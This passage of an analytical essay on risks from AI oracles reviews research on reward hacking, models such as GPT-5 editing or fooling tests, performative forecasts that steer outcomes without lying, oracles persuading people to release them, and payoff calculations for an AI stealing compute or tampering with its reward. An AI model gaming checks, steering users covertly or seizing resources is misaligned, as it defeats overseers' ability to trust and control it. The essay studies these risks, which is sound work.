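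Selection can push the result below average only if the highest scores go to bad answers. Suppose one answer in a million triggers a bug that gives it a score of 100, but acting on it would do harm, so its true value is −10. All other answers have normal errors, as before. A search of 100 answers includes the bad one about once in 10,000 runs, and the true value of the highest-scoring answer still averages 1.8. With 10,000 answers, the average rises to 2.6. With a million, the search includes the bad answer 63 per cent of the time, and the average falls to about −5.

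Ordinary noise and the bug call for different tests. Noise is visible even in a small search, where the winner already falls short of its score, and the shortfall grows gradually. The bug has almost no detectable effect until the search is strong enough to reach it, and until then extra computing improves the answers. The postal service's fake address reader was a loophole of this kind.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists four possible courses for true value as selection gets stronger: steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, a fall followed by a rise, and immediate decline. Premise 4 therefore can't be a law about search in general. More search makes the result worse than an unselected answer only if high scores go with low true value. That can happen because of a bug, or because raising the score uses up something people need, as irrigation used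 up the river in the farming district.

*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) reports an experiment in which a search took longer to reach a loophole that was harder to use, but still reached it. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a language model on problems whose prompts leaked the answer, either directly, such as 12, or as a calculation, such as 3 × 3 + 3. The model learned to exploit the direct leak within a few training steps and needed progressively more steps as the calculation got longer.

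Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, so developers should limit optimisation before they reach it. They also think that strong failure, in which the designers' true objective gets worse as the proxy score rises, is plausibly the default. The hidden bug supports the first claim, because no test with 100 answers would reveal where the collapse begins. The second claim is harder to accept in general, because it depends on how errors relate to value in a particular system, and the results of the experiments are mixed.

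### Experiments with imperfect scores

Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements of overoptimisation, the stage at which further selection by a proxy lowers true value. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and called its scores "gold". This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller reward models on most of those labels, used the smaller models to select answers, and then scored the selected answers with the large model.

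The gold score rose at first and then fell. With *d* for the square root of the KL divergence, the results for best-of-n fitted the curve

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

which peaks at *d* = α/2β. Larger reward models, and models trained on more comparisons, allowed more selection before the decline. Independent normal errors could not have produced a decline at all. Gao and colleagues attribute most of it to answers unlike those in the training data. If longer answers were usually better in training, for instance, a reward model may go on preferring longer ones well past the length at which they stop improving. Extra computing did make the outcome worse in this experiment, but only beyond the peak.

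Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers per question, and it then predicted the curve up to 60,000. This suggests that the breaking point can be predicted, at least when errors grow smoothly. The formula would not help with a sudden loophole, and Gao and colleagues warn that their curves may fail for systems capable of deliberately manipulating the score. KL divergence is also not a fair way to compare methods, because reinforcement learning used far more of it than best-of-n to reach the same gold score.

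Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) ran a newer version of the experiment in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* to study how much selection a given amount of human feedback can support. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained the smaller models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each of 128 new prompts, they drew 8,192 answers and looked for the number of draws at which the gold score peaked. The peak rose roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so each further improvement required many times more data.

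Their theory explains why computing power can't make up the difference. Let *K* be the KL divergence, *M* the number of comparisons, *p* the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt, and σ the standard deviation of true value. The average gain over an unselected answer is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\,\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Once *K* exceeds the second term, raising *K* further cannot raise this limit. An oracle with unlimited computing power would reach that point immediately, and only more information about what people want would then raise the limit. The theory assumes that the values of different responses are independent, much as Marklund and colleagues assumed for outcomes, so a system that generalises well from its comparisons could do better. The theory also limits only the gain, and does not imply that the result must get worse as *K* rises past that point.

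A robot's mistakes can have physical consequences. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran 60 simulated robot tasks, such as putting an apple on a plate or handing over a can without touching a person's hand. At each step, a control model proposed up to 75 short sequences of movements, and a second simulation predicted the result of each and scored it for safety and progress. The researchers put known errors into the second simulation by shifting the predicted positions of objects by about 10 centimetres, or by making the simulated arm respond too weakly or too strongly.

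Across all tasks and types of error, going from 1 proposal to 75 increased the share of runs completed safely from 43.8 to 47.0 per cent. With an accurate simulation, the share reached 49.8 per cent. Extra search therefore helped on average even with a flawed score, though roughly half as much as with an accurate one. It made results worse in some groups of tasks. In the hardest tasks near people, when the simulated arm responded too strongly, safe completion fell from 82 per cent at 30 proposals to 70 per cent at 75, and the share of runs that broke a safety rule rose from 10 to 18 per cent. Khattar and colleagues picked out these groups because they showed the effect, and each figure comes from only 50 runs.

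Their more general finding is that searching more proposals can let more unsafe choices through a safety filter. Their filter rejected every movement predicted to be unsafe, and they recorded the highest-scoring movement that remained. When the number of proposals rose from 5 to 75, the number of unsafe choices rose from 95 to 161. A larger set of proposals contains more dangerous movements that the simulation predicts to be safe, and no rule based on the same simulation can remove them. An oracle that checked its plans with the world model that produced them would have the same problem.

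### Reasoning models and faulty tests

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and its developers can adjust how much computing it uses for them. Many such models learned to reason through reinforcement learning with an automatic checker, and errors in that checker are an obvious thing for them to exploit.

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often models exploit faulty tests. They took programming tasks from two benchmarks, LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench, and altered the tests to contradict the written instructions. The "one-off" version changes a single test to check for a wrong value, while the "conflicting" version includes tests that require two incompatible results. The researchers told the models to follow the instructions and not to change the tests, so a model could pass only by cheating, and the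 ideal score was zero.

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, passed 76 per cent of the one-off tasks based on SWE-bench and 54 per cent of the conflicting ones. It passed 2.9 per cent of the shorter one-off tasks from LiveCodeBench. Some models edited the tests, and others counted the test's calls to their program and gave a different answer each time. In one case GPT-5 returned an object that tested as equal to any text. The same trick defeated the postal service's harness, and GPT-5 found it without searching through all possible programs.

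ImpossibleBench provides less evidence about computing power, because the researchers kept reasoning effort at a medium setting or a fixed budget. They did compare a single submission with up to ten, with feedback on failed tests. The extra attempts raised the average cheating rate on conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 33 to 38 per cent and the pass rate on the original, honest tasks from 80 to 83 per cent. The wording of the instructions had a much larger effect. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, stricter instructions to stop and report flawed tests cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92 to 1 per cent. Letting models flag a task for a human cut GPT-5's rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 54 to 9 per cent.

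Comparisons between models don't settle the question either. Zhong and colleagues found that stronger models generally cheated more, but the newer Claude models in their test cheated less than an older one. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which gives models tasks with tools and opportunities for shortcuts, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 88.5 per cent of tasks and exploited no shortcuts, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero had an exploit rate of 13.9 per cent. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of such tests, reports that DeepSeek-V3, a related model trained without R1-Zero's reinforcement learning, had a rate of only 0.6 per cent. The survey treats this as suggestive evidence about training but does not infer a general effect of scale, because the models also differ in design and the rates depend on the task.

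Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, varied the amount of computing directly. They described a set of trains to a model, said which ones went east, and asked for a general rule, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". A weak checker tested only whether the answer gave the right direction for each train in the example, so a model could pass by listing the eastbound trains by name. To catch this, the researchers renamed the trains and cars and tested the same answer again, because a list of names would then fail while a general rule would still work.

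When Helff and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of GPT-5 mini from low to medium to high, the number of these shortcuts rose from 0 to 32 to 84. This is the clearest case here of more computing while answering leading to more exploitation. About 70 per cent of the shortcuts at high effort came from the most complex quarter of the tasks. In ImpossibleBench, by contrast, models cheated more on the impossible versions of easier tasks, perhaps because a model has to understand a complicated program before it can cheat its tests. Models without this kind of reinforcement learning, including GPT-4o, produced no shortcuts on Helff and colleagues' tasks.

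Evidence from models' internal activations is mixed. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) compared step-by-step reasoning with direct answers in models partly trained to exploit rewards. Reasoning strengthened the internal signals associated with reward hacking in the Llama and Falcon families, but in Qwen the effect was weaker or reversed. These signals don't measure how often a model would cheat.

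Helff and colleagues also trained two copies of one model in the same way except for the checker. With the weak checker, a gap opened midway through training between the model's rewards and those the renaming test would have given it, and the gap kept widening. With the renaming test as the checker, the gap stayed near zero. Correcting the flawed measure therefore removed the incentive to cheat without reducing the amount of training. This correction was possible because a rule about trains has an exact definition that still applies when the names are changed, but nobody has a comparable test for whether a plan to cure cancer is good for people.

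## How an answer can change the world

A badly chosen answer can do harm only if it has some effect outside the search that produced it. Premise 5 is that answers, or the work of computing them, have such effects. This could happen in several ways, which require very different assumptions about the oracle. A true forecast can change what people do even if the oracle has no aims, but an oracle would need an aim and a great deal of planning to steer people with a long series of answers.

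### Forecasts that change what they forecast

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that nobody could forecast the economy with theory and statistics alone, because an authoritative forecast changes what people do and therefore the outcome. Similarly, if a traffic service announces that a road is clear, drivers switch to it and fill it up. Predictions can also be self-fulfilling. When a video site predicts that a visitor will like a video, it displays the video prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it.

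Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) describe in *Performative Prediction* the reply that Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, gave in 1954. Let *R*(*p*) be the outcome that follows when a forecaster publishes *p*, with both measured from 0 to 1. The forecast is correct if *R*(*p*) = *p*. The outcome can't be lower than a forecast of 0 or higher than a forecast of 1. If *R* is continuous, the outcome must therefore equal the forecast for at least one value of *p*.

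There may be no correct forecast if people's response changes abruptly at some threshold. Suppose every driver takes a road if the service puts the chance of a jam below 50 per cent, and avoids it otherwise. Any forecast below 50 per cent causes a jam and any other forecast prevents one, so no forecast is correct.

The 1954 result also leaves open how many correct forecasts there are. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, applies this to oracles. Let *B* be the event in question and *A* the known background. An answer *p* is self-consistent if it still holds after the oracle has announced it:

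$$P(B \mid A,\ \text{answer} = p) = p$$

In Heitzig's example, a founder asks how likely her start-up is to succeed. Her investors will read the answer too, and it will affect how much money they provide and how hard everyone works. If nobody hears an answer, the chance of success is 0.4. The first two columns below come from Heitzig's formula for how the chance of success depends on the answer announced. The third column is the expected squared error, counting success as 1 and failure as 0.

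| Announced chance | Actual chance after the announcement | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 0.4 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Three answers, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, are self-consistent. The founder's question gives no reason to prefer one of them, but the oracle's choice largely determines whether her company survives. Because 0.1 and 0.9 have the same expected error, something other than accuracy has to break the tie, such as the order in which the search considers answers.

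Heitzig calls this choice a lever that a capable system could learn to pull. Suppose the oracle slightly favours outcomes in which its customers have more money to spend on it. It could answer 0.9 here and make similar choices for thousands of other founders without giving a false answer. An auditor checking its record would find that companies given a 90 per cent chance succeeded 90 per cent of the time. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows more generally that a predictor can shape outcomes while its predictions remain computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes.

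### Learning and steering

Machine learning researchers call a forecast performative if it influences what it forecasts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges the borrower a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A *stable* predictor is the best one for the data that result from using it. The founder's self-consistent answers are stable in this sense. An *optimal* predictor has the lowest error when each predictor is scored after people have reacted to it.

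The table shows that these standards can differ widely. The answers 0 and 1 have the lowest errors, but neither is true. Announcing that the start-up is certain to fail leaves it with a 5 per cent chance of succeeding. This small inaccuracy adds less to the oracle's error than making the outcome easier to predict takes away.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two sources of low error, which they call learning and steering. If nobody hears the forecast, the answer 0 has an expected error of 0.40, much worse than the 0.24 for the answer 0.4. Announcing 0 lowers its error from 0.40 to 0.05, and that whole reduction comes from steering. An oracle that considered every possible answer, and scored each by its error after the announcement, would choose either the answer that ruins the founder or the one that guarantees her success. Requiring self-consistency excludes those two answers but still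 leaves a choice among three.

This problem differs from Goodhart's law, and *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) warns against treating performative prediction as a new name for that law. If the oracle answers 0.9, its measure of accuracy is still perfectly good, but accuracy doesn't determine the answer.

Steering can also happen without anyone choosing an outcome. Developers usually retrain a system when its data changes. Suppose an oracle answers the same question for many similar start-ups, beginning with 0.4. The companies that hear this succeed 31 per cent of the time, so after retraining it answers 0.31. The next group succeeds 23 per cent of the time, and the forecasts continue down to 0.1, where they match the data and retraining no longer changes them. An oracle that began at 0.85 would have moved up to 0.9. Stable forecasts can still be poor, even when judged only on accuracy.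 *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case in which this kind of process converges on the predictor with the highest error.

According to *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), performative effects, in which a prediction changes the outcome it describes, occur whenever a prediction concerns people. But such an effect doesn't always give the oracle a choice between true answers. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) imagine companies whose profit, once investors have read a forecast of it, is 70 per cent of what it would have been without the forecast plus 60 per cent of the forecast figure. For a company that would have made 6, a forecast of 10.5 raises the profit by three-quarters, to exactly 10.5, and no other forecast would come true.

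Two different answers can both be true only if people react very strongly to them. For both 0.1 and 0.9 to be true, raising the announced chance by 80 percentage points must also raise the real chance by 80 points. If the real chance always moves less than the announced one, only one answer can be true. Investors, voters or bank depositors might sometimes react strongly enough, but a forecast wouldn't affect a hurricane. An oracle could therefore choose between true answers only for a limited set of questions, though these include some that governments would most want to ask.

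Heitzig doesn't think oracles should stop influencing people, since people consult them to act on the answers. He would remove the oracle's choice of which answer to give by having it report a set of values under a fixed rule. Others would ask the oracle for the answer that would be correct if nobody read it.

### Plans and designs

A founder's forecast has three true answers for the oracle to choose from, but a request for a design can have vastly more acceptable answers. Suppose engineers ask for the design of a control chip and receive a file of one megabyte, or 8 million bits. Even if only one in 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> possible files meets every requirement they listed, 2<sup>7,000,000</sup> files do. The oracle chooses among these by its own criterion, so the chip may have many properties that nobody asked about.

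If the criterion ignores a design's hidden properties, the engineers get whichever ones happen to accompany a high score. If the criterion scores designs by their effects on the world, a hidden property might be the reason the oracle chose the design. For example, a chip that made its owners more dependent on the oracle could score higher than an equally fast chip that didn't. The second case is more dangerous, but it requires an oracle that predicts how people will use its designs and ranks some of those uses above others.

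Unrequested effects are common even in simple systems. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems surprising the researchers who worked on them. In one, researchers trained AI agents to win small battles in the computer game StarCraft II. Scores rose, and training seemed to be going well. When the researchers watched the battles, they saw that the agents had learned to run out of the area in which they controlled their units. The game's built-in AI then took over and fought quite competently. The agents had met the stated goal by handing control to another system, which the researchers couldn't tell from the scores.

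In another account, a system was trained entirely inside a learned model of the game Doom. It found a way to move that stopped the monsters' fireballs from forming, but this doesn't work in the real game. An oracle that used its own model of chemistry to design a chemical plant could likewise produce one that works only in that model. Its report would look excellent, because it would have tested the design in the same faulty model.

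People can test a design before they build it, and checking is often much easier than designing. A small program can verify every line of a mathematical proof, however strange, and a drug has to pass trials before doctors prescribe it. These checks are a good safeguard when the requirements are exact, or when harm would show up early and on a small scale. They work less well for a plan whose effects take decades to appear, or for a device that depends on something the testers held constant.

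### Yes-or-no answers and persuasion

An oracle that may only say "yes" or "no" can't convey a whole design in a single answer. Some people argue that it could still steer events if it answered enough questions. Suppose it has worked out a procedure that would achieve an aim it has. The procedure can be written as a finite string of ones and zeros. The oracle answers honestly until its users trust it completely. Then it gives them the string by answering questions such as "Is the first bit 1?", and they carry out the procedure.

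The weak step is the questions, because the users choose them. Nobody would ask for the first bit of a text unless they wanted a text from the oracle. If they did, they could obtain a one-megabyte program with 8 million questions, and the restriction to "yes" and "no" would only slow the delivery. The danger would then be the same as with any other design that nobody can check. But users who ask about rainfall and drug doses will read each answer as being about those subjects, so nobody would carry out the procedure even if the answers happened to spell it out in binary.

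A better version of the argument doesn't need a hidden text. Each answer affects what people do and what they ask next. Twenty yes-or-no answers can form about a million different sequences, and each sequence might lead to a different course of events. An oracle willing to lie could choose any of them, but it would lose its users' trust if they caught it. To avoid that risk, it could choose freely only when nobody could check the answer, or when either answer would come true once announced. If one question in ten meets either condition, the oracle needs 200 questions to choose among the same million courses.

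To use this freedom, the oracle would have to predict people's questions and actions over all 200 steps. One of the million courses would also have to serve its aim much better than the others, and nothing guarantees that. The argument therefore describes what a very capable oracle with a long-term aim might do, but it doesn't prove that every yes-or-no oracle steers events.

Similarly, Armstrong and O'Rourke think it highly unlikely that a single "yes" or "no" would lead people to release an oracle from confinement. But if the oracle's reward depends on what happens over many questions, it might give answers that are individually harmless but dangerous together. The same could happen if two oracles each supplied five bits of a ten-bit answer. They recommend settling the reward for each answer before asking the next question. Writing all the questions in advance would also help, because no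 answer could then change the next question, although it could still change what people do afterwards.

Longer answers leave more room for persuasion. An oracle might trick its users, pretend to be benevolent, or offer them something they want. Armstrong and O'Rourke say it is unclear how easily anyone could manipulate people through answers alone. They mention informal experiments in which one person played a confined oracle and, surprisingly often, persuaded another to release it. Those were games between volunteers, so they show that someone determined to keep an oracle confined can give in, but not how often this would happen in an organisation that requires several people to agree.

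### The circuit that became a radio

A machine that nobody consults still has physical effects, since it draws power and gives off heat and radio waves. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) is the usual evidence that a search can exploit such effects. It reports that a search for an oscillator produced a radio receiver instead.

The experiment used a board of programmable switches that could connect ten transistors in many ways. An evolutionary algorithm proposed sets of connections, tested each on the real board, and kept and recombined the best-scoring sets. The target was a steady signal that repeated 25,000 times a second. Engineers normally time such a circuit with a capacitor, but Layzell wanted to know whether evolution could do without one. MIRI's retelling, in which the circuit avoided the board's built-in capacitors, is wrong on this point because the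 experiment deliberately supplied none.

In early trials, Layzell rewarded circuits only if they oscillated. Randomly connected circuits almost never do, so the search had nothing to improve. He then also rewarded a strong output, even if it was only noise. Half of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1 per cent of the target frequency. Some other circuits scored well but gave a weak signal whose frequency jumped about. These were the radio receivers, and the waves they picked up from nearby computers were steady enough during the two thousandths of a second when the equipment took its measurements.

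Replacing the transistors in the real oscillators with nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30 per cent. A simulation that included all the stray capacitance the researchers expected didn't oscillate. Some oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a nearby soldering iron, and circuits in earlier experiments had worked only while connected to the oscilloscope measuring them. Designs like these may fail in another laboratory even after passing every test in the first.

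The experiment shows that a search can use any physical influence that changes its score, whether or not the designers thought of it. A simple algorithm and ten transistors were enough, so this didn't take much computing power. The algorithm only compared scores and had no representation of radio waves or computers, so the experiment does not show intent. A system that deliberately took over other machines to help compute an answer would need to know that those machines existed and plan how to reach them.

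The radio is also limited evidence that an oracle could affect the outside world. The circuit received a signal its makers hadn't meant to supply, but it didn't affect the computers that produced the signal. The closest parallel is a confined oracle that obtains information its owners believed they had withheld.

Bird and Layzell give three conditions for such a surprise. The device must operate in the physical world, its parts must have no fixed function, and those parts must be sensitive to many kinds of disturbance. Ordinary computers meet the last two conditions poorly, because their designers force each transistor towards one of two states and suppress the rest of its behaviour. A search through programs on such a computer would affect the room's temperature, but it would select programs for that effect only if the temperature changed their scores. The risk is higher for an oracle that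 tests its designs on real equipment.

### Agents inside a universal predictor

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has argued that a predictor with no aims of its own could still give answers that serve someone else's aims. His argument concerns a predictor that initially gives shorter programs more weight, as AIXI does, but only averages their predictions and takes no actions. These initial weights are called the universal prior, or Solomonoff prior. Like AIXI, the full version requires more than unlimited computing power, but a version that limits the programs' length and running time would be a finite computation.

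Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, explains the argument with a predictor that has to guess what a person will type next. One program might simulate the person and the room. Another might simulate the whole universe from its beginning and then pick out the keyboard. The second takes far longer to run, but the predictor weights programs only by length, and the second may be shorter because the early universe was simpler than a room with a person in it.

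Another program might simulate a different universe with simple laws, in which intelligent beings evolve. These beings might realise that universal predictors elsewhere will consider programs like the one that produces them. They could then simulate our world, work out what the person will type, and display it in whatever part of their own universe such a program would most simply use as its output. They would predict correctly until somebody was about to use the predictor for an important decision, when they could display a false prediction that served their own aims.

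Xu estimates that specifying such a universe takes between 10 and 1,000 bytes. The Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule, needs only a few bytes. A starting pattern and a method of reading the output add perhaps ten more. By contrast, Xu thinks a program must contain at least a megabyte of information to match everything the predictor has observed by the time of an important decision.

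The weight of such a program relative to the best honest one depends on their total lengths. If one is 10 bits shorter than the other, it gets about a thousand times as much weight. The honest program needs many bits to locate one particular keyboard in the universe. The beings can save some of these bits because they care only about places where someone uses a universal predictor for important decisions. Xu's guesses imply that concentrating on these places gains them a factor of between a billion and a trillion, equivalent to 30 to 40 bits.

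One objection is that a program that predicts accurately and later switches to false predictions must be longer than one that always predicts accurately. Xu replies that nobody has to write the switch into the program, because the beings decide to lie as the simulation runs. Another objection is that beings with different aims would cancel one another out. Xu thinks the simplest universe whose inhabitants care about a given decision might outweigh all the others. A harder objection to answer is that the beings can't observe which part of their universe the program reads as its output. Xu suggests they could send the same message through many simple channels, but they would still be guessing which part the program reads.

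A mathematical guarantee also limits a universal predictor's total error, but it doesn't rule out a few well-timed lies. Suppose the guarantee allows a million bits of error. A prediction that gives the truth a probability of one in a thousand uses about 10 bits, so the predictor could make 100,000 such mistakes and stay within the limit.

Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, describes being partly persuaded by the argument after earlier scepticism. A universal predictor has no built-in information that it is running on a computer, so its prior doesn't favour data from a camera on a robot over data from the inside of a star. An honest program has to use bits to specify where the data comes from, while a universe full of beings interested in decision-makers provides much of this information with almost no extra bits.

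Wyeth still doubts that the prior is malign in practice, because the argument depends on many assumptions. The other universe must be simple, and intelligent life must evolve there fairly early. Its inhabitants must care strongly about influencing universes they can never visit, have enough computing power to simulate them, and perhaps coordinate with rivals in other universes. Our universe must be computable and preferably simple. Even then, the hostile program has no overwhelming advantage initially, and it loses weight over time if the expected interference never comes.

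Nobody has calculated the program lengths needed to decide this, and a difference of a few dozen bits between programs of millions of bits could reverse the result. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) notes that the prior is defined relative to a choice of universal machine, so the lengths also depend on the programming language. The argument is therefore a poor basis for estimating risk. It does show that even if "predict accurately" is a harmless objective, the program that scores best on it can contain an agent with other aims, which inspecting the objective would not reveal.

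### Minds inside a search

A very large search might also do harm before it produces any answer. Some philosophers think that running the right program is enough to create a mind that can suffer, though others dispute this. The postal service's search runs every program of up to 100 megabytes for an enormous number of steps. If a program of that size can be such a mind, the search will run it and a huge number of variants, then discard them all because they can't read addresses. A universal predictor could do the same on a larger scale, since the simulated beings in Christiano's argument might also be able to suffer.

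Running the shortest programs first and stopping at the first success would reduce the number of such minds but couldn't guarantee there were none. Restricting what people do with the answer wouldn't prevent the suffering, because it would already have happened.

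## Computing power as a resource the system would want

In most of the argument so far, the owners supply the computing power. The system might also try to get more of it, which is the second channel in premise 5. This could cause harm before the system had given any answers, but only if it had some other way of acting on the world.

### Minsky's machine

In the usual illustration, someone tells a machine to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about where a certain function equals zero. The machine concludes that its own hardware may not be enough, so it takes over the Earth's computers and then turns the rest of the planet into more of them. The machine isn't hostile to people, but it can use the material that they and everything they live on are made of.

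Writers usually credit this story to Marvin Minsky, a founder of the AI laboratory at MIT, but the evidence is thin. The 2003 edition of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* says only that Minsky "once suggested" it. Drexler (2015), in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, recalls a conversation with Minsky from about 1990, but in that version the machine converts the resources of the universe in trying to play perfect chess. Minsky's 1984 epilogue to Vernor Vinge's novel *True Names* doesn't mention the Riemann hypothesis, but it warns that once programs can make themselves more powerful, "the slightest accident of careless design" could lead them to put their goals ahead of ours.

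Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) has a scenario called "The Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe", in which the AI turns the solar system into computronium. Bostrom used the same version in *Superintelligence*. The LessWrong entry *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* says the idea "possibly originates" with Minsky, and the evidence supports little more than that. He clearly discussed machines that convert everything into computers, but his connection with the Riemann hypothesis rests on other people's reports.

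Yudkowsky's 2001 text describes two ways the catastrophe could happen. In the first, the AI cares about people and is proving the hypothesis because somebody asked, but it fails to foresee what its plan would do to them. He thought this unlikely, because a rough check on how many grams of matter a plan affects would prompt a closer look, and an AI able to dismantle the solar system should be able to notice the victims. He added that if such mistakes were a serious problem, laboratories would see many harmless ones first. In the second, the proof is the AI's ultimate goal, perhaps its only one. More intelligence doesn't help in this case, because the AI can already foresee the deaths and its objective gives them no weight.

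### The proof of November 2026

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model Claude. The proof is in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), it runs to 17 million lines and is correct. Dozens of people compiled it, and two independent tools confirmed that it proves the standard formal statement of the hypothesis. Several separate programs then checked the proof itself.

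Alpöge and Claude both contributed a great deal to the proof. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement in which Alpöge says that he had the two of them combine two ideas from a simpler setting and found the right situation to apply them to, after which "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (Marcus, 2026) emphasises the months of expert guidance and doubts that current AI could have done it alone. Nobody outside the project seems to know how much computing it took. A 2026 post on the blog Grey Enlightenment, about why an ordinary paid subscription would not have been enough, argues that the amount was central to the result but notes that Alpöge hasn't disclosed it.

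Whatever the figure, it was far less than a planet's worth of computing power. Ngo had guessed, in the discussion of plans for curing cancer, that proving this hypothesis wouldn't require the dangerous kind of plan, and he was right about the actual proof. None of these accounts describes Claude taking computers it hadn't been given. But the project didn't reproduce Minsky's conditions. A mathematician chose the approach, the available hardware was enough, and nobody had built a system with the proof as its only goal.

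Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, gives two opposite readings of the news. Yudkowsky said that people had named the hypothesis in advance, more often than any other result, as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. He expects the methods to carry over to anything that can be tested reliably, including the improvement of AI itself. Williams replies that the ability might not extend much beyond mathematics and programming. They disagree about how capable these systems are. The thought experiment also requires a claim about what the system would want, and a proof found with the hardware already available is poor evidence for or against that claim.

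A proof checker is a test harness, and a search can exploit its bugs. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, reports that AI models found a spate of bugs in Lean's checkers that year. Some people worried that an agent would exploit such a bug instead of writing a real proof. Breitner, who wrote one of the programs that checked Alpöge's proof, had not seen an agent try this unless asked to. His checker comes with a formal proof that, given the usual axioms of set theory, it can't accept a false theorem. Few other questions people might ask an oracle have answers that can be tested this strictly.

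### When taking more computers pays

Suppose a system's only goal is to find a proof. With its own hardware it would succeed with probability *p*, and with stolen hardware with probability *p*′. If it tries to steal, people stop it with probability *q*, and it then fails completely. Stealing is the better choice if

$$(1-q)\,p' > p$$

A system with a 90 per cent chance of success has little to gain from stealing hardware. Even if the stolen hardware made success certain, theft would improve the system's chances only if the risk of being stopped were below 10 per cent. If *p* is 1 per cent and the extra hardware would raise it to 50 per cent, theft improves the system's chances at any risk below 98 per cent. The incentive to steal is therefore greatest on tasks the system can't otherwise do.

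The value of extra computing power also depends on how well the system uses it. A crude search might try every possible proof in order of length. Each extra bit of length doubles the number of candidates, so 10<sup>20</sup> times as much hardware lets the search reach only 66 bits further, or about eight characters. Such a search would gain almost nothing from a planet full of computers, while a system whose methods improve steadily with more computing would gain far more. But if a system's objective gives weight only to the proof, even a tiny gain justifies stealing computing power whenever the risk is smaller still.

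A system with unlimited computing power has no motive to seize more computers. Suppose we know that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis exists and roughly how long it is. An unlimited computer could check every file up to that length and be certain of finding a proof. Its chance of success is 1 with or without the extra computers (*p* = *p*′ = 1), so any risk of being stopped makes seizing them the worse choice. Minsky's machine is dangerous because its computing power is limited. The case against oracles often assumes that the system has unlimited power to search and also that it would take over the world's computers to get more, which is inconsistent. The worry about seized hardware applies to systems that are powerful enough to plan the seizure but would still benefit from it.

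### What an unlimited computer would still lack

An oracle with unlimited computing power might still want other resources, most clearly data. Unlike the truth of the Riemann hypothesis, the result of next month's election doesn't follow from mathematical axioms. If an oracle estimates support for a close proposal from a random sample of *n* voters, its typical error is about 0.5/√*n*, or 5 percentage points with 100 voters and half a point with 10,000, however much computation it does on the replies. An oracle scored on accuracy would do better if it could question more people or read their messages.

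Energy is a less obvious need, because calculation is assumed to use no resources. But an oracle that wanted a measurement would still need energy for the instruments, and a physical machine stops working if somebody cuts off its power.

A system trained by reward could also want to secure that reward. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, by Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne (2022), describes a hypothetical box that displays a number between 0 and 1 showing how well the world is going. A camera reads the number and passes it to an agent as its reward. The agent's experience fits two explanations equally well, since its reward could be the number on the box or the number the camera sees. It can find out which by holding a piece of paper marked "1" in front of the camera. If the reward goes up, the second explanation is right, and the agent knows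 how to get the maximum without improving the world.

AIXI would do the same with a scoring box it could tamper with. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne add that an agent that has taken control of the camera still has to keep it. Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 in each cycle until it loses control, which happens with probability *h* per cycle. Its expected total over a very long life is about 1/*h*, so reducing *h* from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000 raises the total from about 1,000 to about 10,000. Better defences keep increasing the expected total substantially until the expected period of control is much longer than the agent's remaining life. The agent could put almost any amount of energy into defences, including energy that people need to grow food.

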